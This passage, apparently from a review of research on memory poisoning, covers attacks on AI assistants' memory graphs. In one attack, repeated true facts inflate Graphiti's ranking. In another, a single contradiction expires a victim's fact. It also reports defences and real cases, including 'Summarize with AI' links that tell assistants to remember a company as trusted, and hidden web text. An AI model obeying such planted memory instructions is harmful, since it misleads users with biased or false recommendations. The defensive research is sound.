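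Deleting the suspect edges and searching again avoids the problem. In a closely matched set of tests, this recovered a correct record on 59.1% of questions, but it required knowing which edges were malicious. The own-records rule did almost as well and required knowing only who had written each edge.

### Repeating true facts, and expiring them

Selection steering did the most damage on Graphiti. One of its optional settings ranks facts by how many times people have mentioned them, and resubmitting a fact already in the graph raises its count by one. The attacker can therefore repeat some of the victim's own true but irrelevant facts until they push the relevant one out of the top ten.

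Fei and colleagues tested this on 162 questions, 66 of which the agent answered correctly before the attack. After the attacker resubmitted a median of five facts, the agent got 70% of those 66 wrong, compared with 2% after harmless additions. With the own-records rule, which counted a repeat only if it came from the victim or the fact's original writer, all but one of the 66 answers stayed correct.

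The researchers chose the 162 questions from a set of 430 because ten resubmissions would be enough for them, so the 70% doesn't apply to questions in general. Graphiti's default ranking was not affected. Fei and colleagues found that five of ten ranking methods across five memory systems could be steered, mostly because edges could raise a score without limit.

A second attack on Graphiti needs only one ordinary sentence that contradicts a stored fact. Graphiti then marks the old fact as expired, no matter who made the new statement. One contradiction from the other speaker expired the victim's fact in 158 of 187 cases. An agent that searched only unexpired facts then got 64% of its previously correct answers wrong. A-MemGuard, a defence that looks for disagreement among retrieved memories, prevented none of the 42 harmful cases and spoiled nine of the 42 original answers. The own-records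 rule, combined with a check on each record's author, lost only one answer.

The proof doesn't cover either Graphiti attack, since neither uses PageRank. Also, if only a fact's writer or the victim can expire it, outdated facts could stay in place when someone else has the correct information.

### Attempts in real use

Microsoft (2026) provides the clearest evidence of real attempts to poison assistants' memories. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links in email traffic. Many companies put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. A click opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

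All of these came from real businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft writes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, but gives no figures for how many people clicked or received different recommendations. The prompts targeted individual users' saved memories, and the report doesn't mention graphs. It therefore shows that companies have a motive to plant false memories and are trying to, but not that anyone has poisoned a shared graph.

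In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a warning from the security company Forcepoint, which made up a scenario to illustrate the risk. Hidden text on a web page makes an assistant remember a certain firm as the official provider of emergency travel bookings. A month later, the assistant recommends the firm to a user whose flight has been cancelled. TechRadar also cites MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries and succeeded more than 70% of the time, but notes that the test conditions were idealised.

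The graph attacks described above were also demonstrations. The *Oracle Poisoning* researchers had permission to test the company's graph, Luo and colleagues used sandboxed memories, and the misdirected payments in Fei and colleagues' tests were made only on a simulated ledger.
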